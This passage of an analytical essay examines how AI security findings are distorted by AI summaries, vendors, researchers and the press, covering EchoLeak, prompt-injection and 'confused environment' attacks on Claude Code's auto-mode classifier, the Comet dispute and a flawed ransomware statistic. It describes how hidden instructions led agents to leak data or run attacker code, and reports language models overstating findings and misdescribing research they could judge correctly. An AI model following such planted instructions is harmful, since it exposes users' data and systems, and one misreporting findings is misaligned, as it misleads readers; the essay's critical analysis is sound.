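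The larger difficulty is finding a reliable baseline. Health researchers could compare each story with a peer-reviewed paper, but for many AI security findings the fullest account is a company's own report, which sometimes is also the publicity. In those cases, a study that followed Sumner's method would find no exaggeration, however inflated the report was. Threat reports are the hardest to use as a baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow confident attribution. Test results can overstate a model's abilities if the answers were in its training data, or understate them if the testers failed to draw out what it can do.

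Health news also has no regular equivalent of a vendor's reply to researchers who have broken into its product. Studies of health press releases therefore leave out one of the stages at which findings are most likely to be understated.

Recent studies of AI and cybersecurity news measure what the coverage emphasizes. Meissner, Wilke and Puikytė (2025), in *How is cybersecurity discussed across media channels?*, analyzed 574 articles from leading German outlets and 242,715 tweets, and found that the articles stressed threats more often than ways to protect oneself. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI emphasizes caution more than innovation or collaboration. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets' attention to most AI risks varied by country, but the differences for privacy and security were not statistically significant.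 An article's emphasis doesn't show whether it reports a finding accurately, so these results don't measure how faithful the coverage was. No study seems to have counted how often news about AI security departs from the research behind it.

### AI-written summaries

AI can now alter a finding before a reporter has read it, while the reporter writes, or when a reader asks a chatbot about the story. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) gives an example of the first. Google's Gemini 3 found the right study of heat waves in China and the right supplementary table, but left out the table's figures. A journalist who relied on that answer would not have known an estimate existed. American newspapers also publish AI-generated text, usually without saying so, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

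Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested what happens to the scope of a finding. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals. A summary overgeneralized if it made one of three changes that the original had not made:

- dropping the quantity or group, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients
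- moving from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in a sample becomes what happens
- turning a description into a recommendation

According to one original text, two doses of the drug dulaglutide, given weekly for 26 weeks, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

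The same changes would do harm in security. For example, "Hidden text made Quillby 4.2 leak files in 30 of 50 trials" would become "hidden text makes AI assistants leak files." But a change of tense alone often misleads nobody, so the measure also counts some rewording that few readers would act on.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a generalized conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o produced such conclusions for 65 of the abstracts and Llama 3.3 for 89. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Human experts also summarized full medical articles for other doctors, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of those articles as in the experts'. A university press office might have generalized more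 often than these experts, who had no reason to attract a wide audience.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a generalized conclusion. The number of such summaries rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

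Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) misstated one of the study's results. It reported that summaries by Llama 3.3 were 39 times as likely to generalize as the original abstracts. Because 20 percent of the originals generalize, the most any model could do is generalize five times as often. The figure of 39 is an odds ratio. Odds are the share of texts that generalize divided by the share that don't, which is 20/80, or 0.25, for the originals and 89/11, or about 8.1, for Llama. The second figure is 32 times the first, and a statistical model that adjusts for other factors gives 39. Llama generalized about four and a half times as often as the originals. The mistake is also in the paper, which describes its odds ratios as so many times "more likely," so checking the story against the paper would not have revealed it.

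Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* reported that models "produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases." The 73 percent is the share of Llama 3.3's summaries that drew broader conclusions than the original when the model was given the instruction that backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether those broader conclusions were false.

### Newer models

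All ten of those models are old by late-2026 standards. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings rewritten by several later models sound as certain as the originals. They had the models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers as *The New York Times* might report them. GPT-5.4 changed how certain the finding sounded in 46 percent of the sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70 percent. In real news stories about the same findings, the figure was 24 percent. That comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context and other aims, but it doesn't support the idea that models merely copy science reporters' habits.

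The models erred in different directions. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50 percent of the findings sound more certain and 20 percent less certain. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 32 and 24 percent. GPT-5.4 more often made findings sound less certain (31 percent) than more certain (15 percent). Another AI model judged the certainty of each pair of sentences. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical person's did, though the people agreed with one another only weakly.

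In this study, telling five smaller models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining errors were about evenly split between too much certainty and too little. Asking a model to preserve certainty may have worked better than asking it to be accurate because the request is more specific. The studies also disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee, who measured scope, recommend setting it to zero, but Belem and colleagues, who measured certainty, found that this increased distortion. Both results can be right, in which case lowering the temperature to preserve a claim's scope may distort its certainty.

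Repeated rewriting increased the distortion in some texts. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. In scientific findings, most of the distortion occurred in the first rewrite.

The strongest models tested so far still misdescribe papers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers that the models could not have seen. Their ordinary answers included 43 claims that an existing paper answered the question or nearly did, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

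The models could recognize most of their errors but made them anyway. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra classified 98 percent of the questions as unstudied, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers made this clear. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better and had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers. This could hurt security researchers, because a chatbot might understate a new attack by describing it as a small variation on known work. Zyskind raised Astra's figure from 8 to 95 percent by assembling each answer from the model's separate judgments. The closest an ordinary reader can get to this is to give the model the full paper in a new conversation and ask about one specific claim.

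### The OECD's incident pages

Machine summaries also appear in official records. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects news articles about AI and groups them into entries. The monitor distinguishes incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. The OECD labels the summaries and the reasons for each classification "AI generated" and warns readers not to report them as its official views.

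OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* describes work in which Anthropic's models found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and in reduced versions of the AES cipher. The title refers to encryption standards, but HAWK is neither a standard nor a method of encryption, and the attack on AES did not affect the version that people use. The summary restores the word "weakened," which the title omits, but lists HAWK among "widely used encryption standards." It also mentions unrelated cyberattacks on the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The explanation is correct that the deployed AES standard was not affected, but it misspells the model's name as "Mitos."

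The entry correctly classifies the event as a hazard, since it reports no harm. But the main caveat comes at the end, so someone who sees only the title in a list or search result will believe that AI has broken the encryption that protects their bank account.

The monitor has a second entry on the same research, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*. Its summary is better and refers to "post-quantum candidates and reduced versions of AES." But its explanation includes the claim that AI and future quantum computers together could break Bitcoin's cryptography. Bitcoin doesn't use HAWK, so a weakness in HAWK gives no reason to expect that. The claim most likely came from a cryptocurrency article that the software processed.

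Two entries are too few to judge the monitor's overall accuracy, but they list one piece of research as two hazards, so anyone who counts entries to measure risk would count that research twice. Heavier media coverage could inflate the count even without duplicates. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) makes this point about a separate collection, the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and public submissions and so leans toward newsworthy events. A flaw that a vendor fixes quietly may never enter such a collection.

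## How vendors answer reported flaws

A vendor responding to a reported flaw usually knows more than outsiders can, but also wants to keep its customers calm. Evidence on how accurate these replies are comes from individual cases in which both sides have put their accounts on record.

The replies fall into four types:

- The vendor confirms the flaw and fixes it.
- The vendor confirms the facts but calls them minor.
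- The vendor accepts that the attack works but declines to treat it as a flaw, because the product never promised to stop it.
- The vendor disputes the report as false.

A vendor may respond differently to two reports from the same researcher. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, showed that hidden instructions could make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leak secrets such as access keys. Anthropic quickly fixed the problem, according to the developer site daily.dev. When Rehberger reported another attack on Claude Code in 2026, the company declined to treat it as a vulnerability.

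### EchoLeak and Microsoft

In January 2025 the company Aim Security privately told Microsoft about a flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot drew on that email when the employee later asked it a question, it could pass confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, before the flaw became public on June 11. Microsoft told customers that they didn't need to do anything.

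Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, or critical. The same score appears in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The US vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, or high, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score reflects a judgment that an attacker could read data but not alter it.

The researchers and the press overstated more than Microsoft did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* called the discovery a "world first" and repeated Aim's claim to have found the first zero-click AI vulnerability, one that needs no action from the victim. Willison (2025), a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The earlier attacks he described required the victim to click a link, so Aim's discovery may be new in needing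 no click but not in its general method.

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft issued "emergency patches" for EchoLeak, but by their own timeline the full fix came about four months after the report. They also call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a working product. Only researchers are known to have used it, so "weaponized" makes a proof of concept sound like an attack on real victims.

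It is less certain that criminals never used EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral say only that there was no evidence of exploitation. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because the malicious email could tell Copilot not to mention it and the victim would have noticed at most a broken image. Customers would have had little to report, which leaves Microsoft's own logs as the main evidence.

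### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code normally asks its user to approve risky commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) makes most of those decisions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Part of that evidence came from Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic had commissioned. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the result was the same for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. At least some of the attacks were effective, since 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode.

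A result of 0.00 percent doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 720 independent attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95 percent of the time.

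But ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent. If Claude recognizes a particular trick once, it will probably recognize it the next nine times. In the extreme case, all ten runs of each scenario have the same result, so the repetitions add no information, n is only 72, and the bound rises to about 4 percent.

Figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that attack attempts are not independent of one another. VentureBeat reported that in one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would succeed almost every time. The same model had a success rate of zero in a restricted coding environment, so the setting can matter as much as the model.

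Both bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, and real attackers don't choose their methods at random. Suppose that one in 1,000 possible attacks works reliably, and that an attacker who finds one can reuse it. A random sample of 72 would miss every such attack about 93 percent of the time (0.999⁷² ≈ 0.93).

The test was also easier than a determined attack because Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even without auto mode, these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode added no protection, the same number of attempts would produce zero successes about one time in seven, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. However, Trajectory Labs did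 not test the safeguards built into Anthropic's own browser extension, which might have stopped more attacks.

### Rehberger's attack and Anthropic's reply

On August 26 Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. A hostile website led the agent through steps that each looked harmless, and the agent ended up running the attacker's code. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, another in three of five and a third in four of five. The combined rate is 10 in 15, or 67 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 38 to 88 percent, though this figure is rough because the versions differed. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive," as quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

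Luck can't explain the difference between Rehberger's result and the commissioned test. If the true success rate were 4 percent, the chance of at least 10 successes in 15 runs would be far below one in a billion. Both results can still be correct, because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks, while Rehberger tested an attack that a skilled person had designed for this product. His success rate doesn't show how likely an ordinary user is to encounter such an attack.

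The attack may not belong to the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026) first discussed it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that Claude never follows malicious instructions from the website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack" because the files and errors the agent encounters lead it into danger. He also gave the success rate as 80 percent, which is the highest result from three small tests.

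Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative," a label for reports that it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. According to Rehberger, the company replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature, "not a security guarantee." The reply is public only in his paraphrase, since Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from the news site The Register. Crosley reports that Anthropic sees the real protection as isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

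This is a fair description of what a classifier can do, but Anthropic staff had sounded more confident in the weeks before the launch, when Cat Wu said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, 2026). After the results came out, a colleague of Wu's suggested that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta." The trifecta is Willison's name for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out.

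In the article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Alongside the zero result, it reported that auto mode missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, while the testers missed 86 percent. In a separate exercise by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode still missed 7 percent of deliberately difficult attacks after improvements. Anyone who repeated only the zero left out these failures.

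Crosley defends the reply but criticizes the earlier publicity, arguing that nobody should have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Rehberger sees the reply and the publicity as mixed messages. Crosley's distinction is useful because it locates the distortion in the publicity, which shaped users' expectations, rather than in the reply. But a user who chose auto mode because of the zero would have needed the information in the reply when they saw the publicity.

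Anthropic tightened auto mode soon afterward. A version released on September 1 no longer automatically approved certain risky kinds of network and credential access, and it prompted the user before first reading files outside the project. The release notes don't indicate whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack on auto mode that worked against several Claude models, including Sonnet 5, one of the three models with a zero in the commissioned test.

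### When the attacker is already inside

Vendors sometimes have good reason to reject a report. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the software maintainer defnull describes AI-generated reports that assume an earlier break-in and then present normal behavior as a flaw. One report warned that an attacker who had stolen a program's secret signing key could forge data that the program would trust. The breach in that case is the theft of the key, and the program is working as designed. Another report included a demonstration that called an internal function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it.

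In defnull's experience, reports overstate severity most often when someone asks an AI model to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. The remedy is to require a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, then rate the severity again without counting what the attacker could already do. A real bug that greatly increases the damage from another common bug is an exception and deserves a fix, though usually not a CVE identifier.

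EchoLeak and Rehberger's attack both do well by this standard. The EchoLeak attacker only had to send an email, and Rehberger's attack only needed Claude to open a web page. The dispute over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, is harder to judge.

In November 2025 SquareX, a browser security company, reported that built-in extensions in Perplexity's Comet browser could run any command on a user's computer through a little-documented interface. Its report, *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, describes a demonstration in which a malicious extension posed as a built-in one and the attack ended with ransomware running on the device. Perplexity called the report "entirely false" and an example of "fake security research," according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*.

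SquareX's press release, carried by TechIntelPro, made the finding sound worse than the demonstration did. SquareX warned of "catastrophic" risk and claimed the question was "not if but when Perplexity will be compromised." In the same release, it acknowledged that the malicious extension first had to be sideloaded (installed by hand from outside the normal store). Perplexity pointed out in TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser* that the user must also switch on developer mode. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser security company, said in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the attack had to clear "a significant bar."

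SquareX also mentioned other routes, including a flaw in Perplexity's own website, which would not require the user to install anything. The reported demonstration used only the extension, so the more alarming routes remained possibilities.

These conditions make the finding less severe, but not false. Chrome, Firefox and Edge deliberately stop extensions from running commands on the device, according to Security Buzz. An attacker who already has a malicious extension installed could therefore do more damage in Comet than in those browsers, which brings the case close to defnull's exception.

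The two companies also disagreed about consent. In Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, Perplexity called SquareX's claim of missing consent "categorically false" because users set up local tools themselves and confirm further commands. SquareX replied that its attack had required neither a local tool nor additional consent. Both accounts can be accurate, because Perplexity was describing how people are supposed to use the interface and SquareX was describing how an attacker could misuse it. Perplexity's account therefore doesn't rebut SquareX's claim.

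Perplexity then took steps to block the attack while still disputing it, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. SquareX says that Perplexity made this update silently and that outside researchers had reproduced the attack. A vendor may block an unlikely attack because doing so takes little effort, but there would be nothing to block if the report were entirely false. A more accurate account than either company's would have said that the attack was real but required the user to install a malicious extension in developer mode. That would also have told users what to avoid. Perplexity declined to comment before publication, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and so missed an early chance to publicize that requirement.

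### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to government and business, told Anthropic that its own AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded the startup. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), draws on *The Washington Post*, which had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours and reached meeting notes, pay details and internal chat messages about advanced AI models.

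Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered its systems but said the access was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached the code for its AI systems, the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

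Each company then accused the other of misinterpreting the entry. Cathedral's draft presented it as a warning to American companies and evidence that defenses lag far behind new methods of attack. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the bug bounty program's rules and had not accurately disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had accessed as little data as possible.

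According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, the 12-hour figure is accurate for the route that worked but misleading as a measure of how long it takes to break into the company. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) kept both the attribution and the word "business" in its headline. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) also had "Business" in the headline on the page, but the version for search results and shared links dropped it. Someone who saw only the link could easily think the agents had reached the systems that run Claude.

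AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) also overstated Anthropic's reassurance. One of its headings describes "customer and model data" as unaffected. Anthropic had made a narrower claim, ruling out access to conversations but acknowledging that the systems Cathedral reached contained some customers' business contacts and basic account records.

Alex Stamos, who reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation, concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that connecting outside software to company systems is difficult for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better. His view is useful because neither party employs him, though he is head of security at Cognition, an AI programming company that competes with Claude Code. His assessment doesn't support the idea that the breach was trivial, or Cathedral's larger claims about national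 defense. The seriousness of the breach depends largely on what the chat messages revealed, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

### How often vendors understate

Of the four replies, only Perplexity's "entirely false" clearly understated the finding. Anthropic may also have understated one when it described Cathedral's access as limited. Microsoft rated its own flaw as more severe than the US database did, and Anthropic's answer to Rehberger was more accurate than its staff's earlier publicity. Even if these four replies were a random sample, one in four would be consistent with vendors understating findings anywhere from under 1 percent to about 81 percent of the time.

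Public disputes over reported flaws are not a random sample of vendor responses, because reporters usually don't cover quiet fixes. In August 2025 Rehberger was publishing a report every day, and by the middle of the month Willison (2025) had counted ten AI tools and components among the targets, in *The Summer of Johann*. Few such reports lead to a public argument between two companies.

Suppose vendors receive 1,000 valid reports, 20 lead to public disputes, and vendors understate the flaw in 10 of those. If they answer the other 980 accurately, they understate the flaw in 1 percent of all reports. If they also understate it in one in five of the 980, the total is 206, or about 21 percent. The public record of disputes would be the same in both cases.

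Vendors may also make mistakes in cases that never lead to a public dispute. A finder who has been paid may see no point in arguing over a low severity rating, and a fix on the vendor's servers leaves outsiders no patch to examine. But the public record also omits the many bad reports that vendors rightly reject, which makes vendors look more dismissive than they are. A fair estimate of how often vendors err would need a random sample of all the reports they receive, including those they reject, and independent experts to judge the reports and the replies.

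## The claim that 80 percent of ransomware attacks use AI

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) reported that groups using AI had carried out 80.83 percent of about 2,800 recorded ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at the security company Safe Security. The working paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven," made the much larger claim that AI drove the attacks themselves, and most outlets repeated that version. Within seven months, MIT Sloan had taken the paper down.

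### What the 80.83 percent counted

Siegel and colleagues attribute 2,272 of 2,811 attacks to eight "AI-enabled" groups. They date the attacks to 2024 in one place and to 2023–2024 in another. A later table in the paper, which lists ten groups' attacks by year, shows where the numbers come from.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source the paper cites when it counts the group as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|
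| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Article headlined "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on a group "powered by AI" |
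| Play | 340 | Not counted as AI-enabled |
| Medusa | 199 | Not counted as AI-enabled |

The ten rows add up to 2,811, so the total apparently includes no attacks by other groups. The widely quoted percentage is the share of the ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. Siegel and colleagues also write that the ten groups account for almost 80 percent of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight groups' share of all attacks would be about 65 percent (0.80 × 0.81), whether or not they used AI.

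The paper gives no criterion for deciding that a group used AI. The sentence introducing its list of such groups breaks off where the criterion should be. The list as a whole cites a Microsoft blog post about hackers' use of AI and a GitHub page titled "Threat actors using AI," and some claims about LockBit have separate footnotes. In the count itself, each group has one footnote. For four groups, which together account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (three quarters), the footnote cites an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The source for Akira, judging by its headline, is a prediction about the following year. Only FunkSec's footnote in the count cites a source whose title describes the group as already using AI, and FunkSec accounts for 2.6 percent of the total.

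Even the FunkSec data look unreliable. The paper's table lists 34 attacks by the group in 2023, but *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the annual report of the EU's cybersecurity agency, dates the group's emergence to late 2024 (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025).

Even if all eight groups did use AI, the paper counts all of their attacks, including any that didn't involve it. If the groups used AI in one attack out of 20, it played some part in about 4 percent of the 2,811 attacks (0.81 × 0.05). If they used it every time, the answer is 81 percent. The paper has no data for choosing between these figures, and the true figure could be above 81 percent because Play and Medusa may have used AI too. The share is even harder to estimate for groups that rent their software to other criminals, known as affiliates, because one affiliate's use of AI is weak evidence that others use it.

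Calling an attack "AI-driven" is a stronger claim than saying that it used AI. A criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a ransom note has used AI, but the attack would have gone ahead without the correction.

### How the wording changed

Most of the change happened inside the paper. In the body, the attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI," but the executive summary reads "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks," and the subtitle repeats that claim. Someone who read only the first two pages would have had no reason to suspect that the figure came from counting groups.

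MIT Sloan then published an article by its editorial director, Zach Church, about the research. The article's original wording seems to survive in a Notaspampeanas blog post, *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, which says that 80 percent of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence," a fair paraphrase of "AI-driven."

The trade press followed in September 2025. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, used the same phrase, "powered by artificial intelligence," and wrote that "This statistic isn't theoretical." Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, wrote that "adversaries used AI 80.8% of the time in their attacks." This is milder than the subtitle, because an attack can use AI without being driven by it, but it still presents a count of groups as a count of attacks. Çelebi (2025),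 in *MIT Sloan*, wrote that 80 percent of attacks "now rely on AI." The headline of TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* gave the share of ransomware not powered by AI and predicted that it would shrink further in 2025.

These writers added some vivid details and a forecast, but none of them introduced the central error. Most of the coverage accurately reflected the paper's subtitle. Sivesind also repeated a mistake from one of the paper's tables, which swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta.

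Reporters could have caught the central error without knowing anything about ransomware. The phrase "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" is on page 8, and Sivesind and Rosenquist both repeated details from the same part of the paper. Like the figures from the loss surveys that Florêncio and Herley criticized, the 80 percent figure was easy to repeat without the method behind it, though in this case there was hardly any method.

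### The criticism

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous." His most damaging complaint was that it cited CISA's reports as evidence of AI use, "but CISA never said AI anywhere" (quoted in Pivot to AI's *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*, 2025). If he is right, the footnotes for three quarters of the attacks in the count give no evidence of AI use. The reports are public, so readers can check this complaint themselves.

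Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, wrote that the authors had never explained how they concluded that a group was using AI. He also noted that several groups they described as using AI had stopped operating before 2023. The paper does name Maze, REvil and Conti, all old operations, as examples of AI-powered ransomware, and it describes WannaCry itself as an AI-powered attack. None of these is among the eight groups in the count, so his point about defunct groups doesn't affect the 80.83 percent figure. But the examples do show how loosely the authors used the term "AI-powered". The paper also credits AI with finding a victim's backups and switching off antivirus software, which ordinary programs have done for years.

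The burden of proof was on those who made the 80 percent claim, but some of the criticism also went further than its evidence. Hutchins wrote that he had tracked many of the groups and could testify that they did not use AI. But investigators mostly see what criminals leave on a victim's network and seldom see what they type into a chatbot. Beaumont argued that responders trace most incidents to stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and concluded that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing," as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. His point about how attackers get in is good evidence that AI has not replaced the familiar methods, but it can't rule out that attackers used AI to write the emails that tricked people into giving up their passwords.

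The critics also asked who benefited from the claim, though the count is weak whatever the answer. The title page identifies two authors as Safe Security employees. According to Techzine, two MIT professors also sat on the company's board, and the company was funding the collaboration. The paper discloses neither fact. Safe Security sells an AI security product, and Pivot to AI reported that the company used the paper as evidence of the problem its product was meant to solve. The paper also cites a Safe Security blog post, "How SAFE is transforming cyber risk management," in its recommendations on measuring risk.

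### The withdrawal and the stories that stayed online

MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews," according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. In his reply to the criticism, Siegel said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that companies can prepare for it, and that "we should find a way to measure it," although the paper's title already contains a measurement.

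MIT Sloan also rewrote its article. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, omits the figure. According to an editor's note, the article no longer refers to a working paper that is "being updated following recent reviews." The note doesn't mention the 80 percent figure or describe it as unsupported, so a reader who returned to check the number would find it gone without learning why. In May 2026 the note was unchanged, and the article didn't link to a revised paper.

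Retellings of the claim stayed online after MIT removed the paper. Sivesind's story and TechRadar's first story were still up without a correction in March 2026, and Rosenquist's and Çelebi's retellings were in June. Rosenquist's post directs readers to the address where MIT had hosted the paper. In August 2026, Cyber Security News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* still described the 80 percent figure as "a shocking statistic."

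The same TechRadar writer reported both the claim and its withdrawal. As Pixel Envy pointed out, the writer mentioned in the second story that "several outlets" had cited the paper but not that TechRadar was one of them, and the first story doesn't link to the second. A reader who finds the first story through a search engine may not know that the second exists.

These five stories can't show what proportion of outlets failed to correct the claim, because a search made months later misses deleted stories and finds mainly those left unchanged. But people could clearly still read the claim in many places that didn't mention its withdrawal. TechRadar reported that Google's AI search assistant, unlike the uncorrected stories, had described the figure as "not supported by current data."

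### ENISA's 80 percent

A similar number appeared in an official European report in October 2025. Boutemeur and colleagues wrote in the executive summary that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing "reportedly represented more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide." Phishing means tricking people with fake messages, usually emails. Social engineering, the broader term for manipulating people, also includes fraudulent phone calls and fake website prompts.

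The summary gives no source. The body of the report makes the narrower claim that over 80 percent of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI "to some extent." A footnote there leads to the *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training and email protection. In its announcement of that report, KnowBe4 said that 82.6 percent of "all phishing emails analyzed" had "exhibited some use of AI." *Key Takeaways from the KnowBe4 2025 Phishing Threat Trends Report* (Dyer, 2025) says that the statistics are the company's own unless it cites another source.

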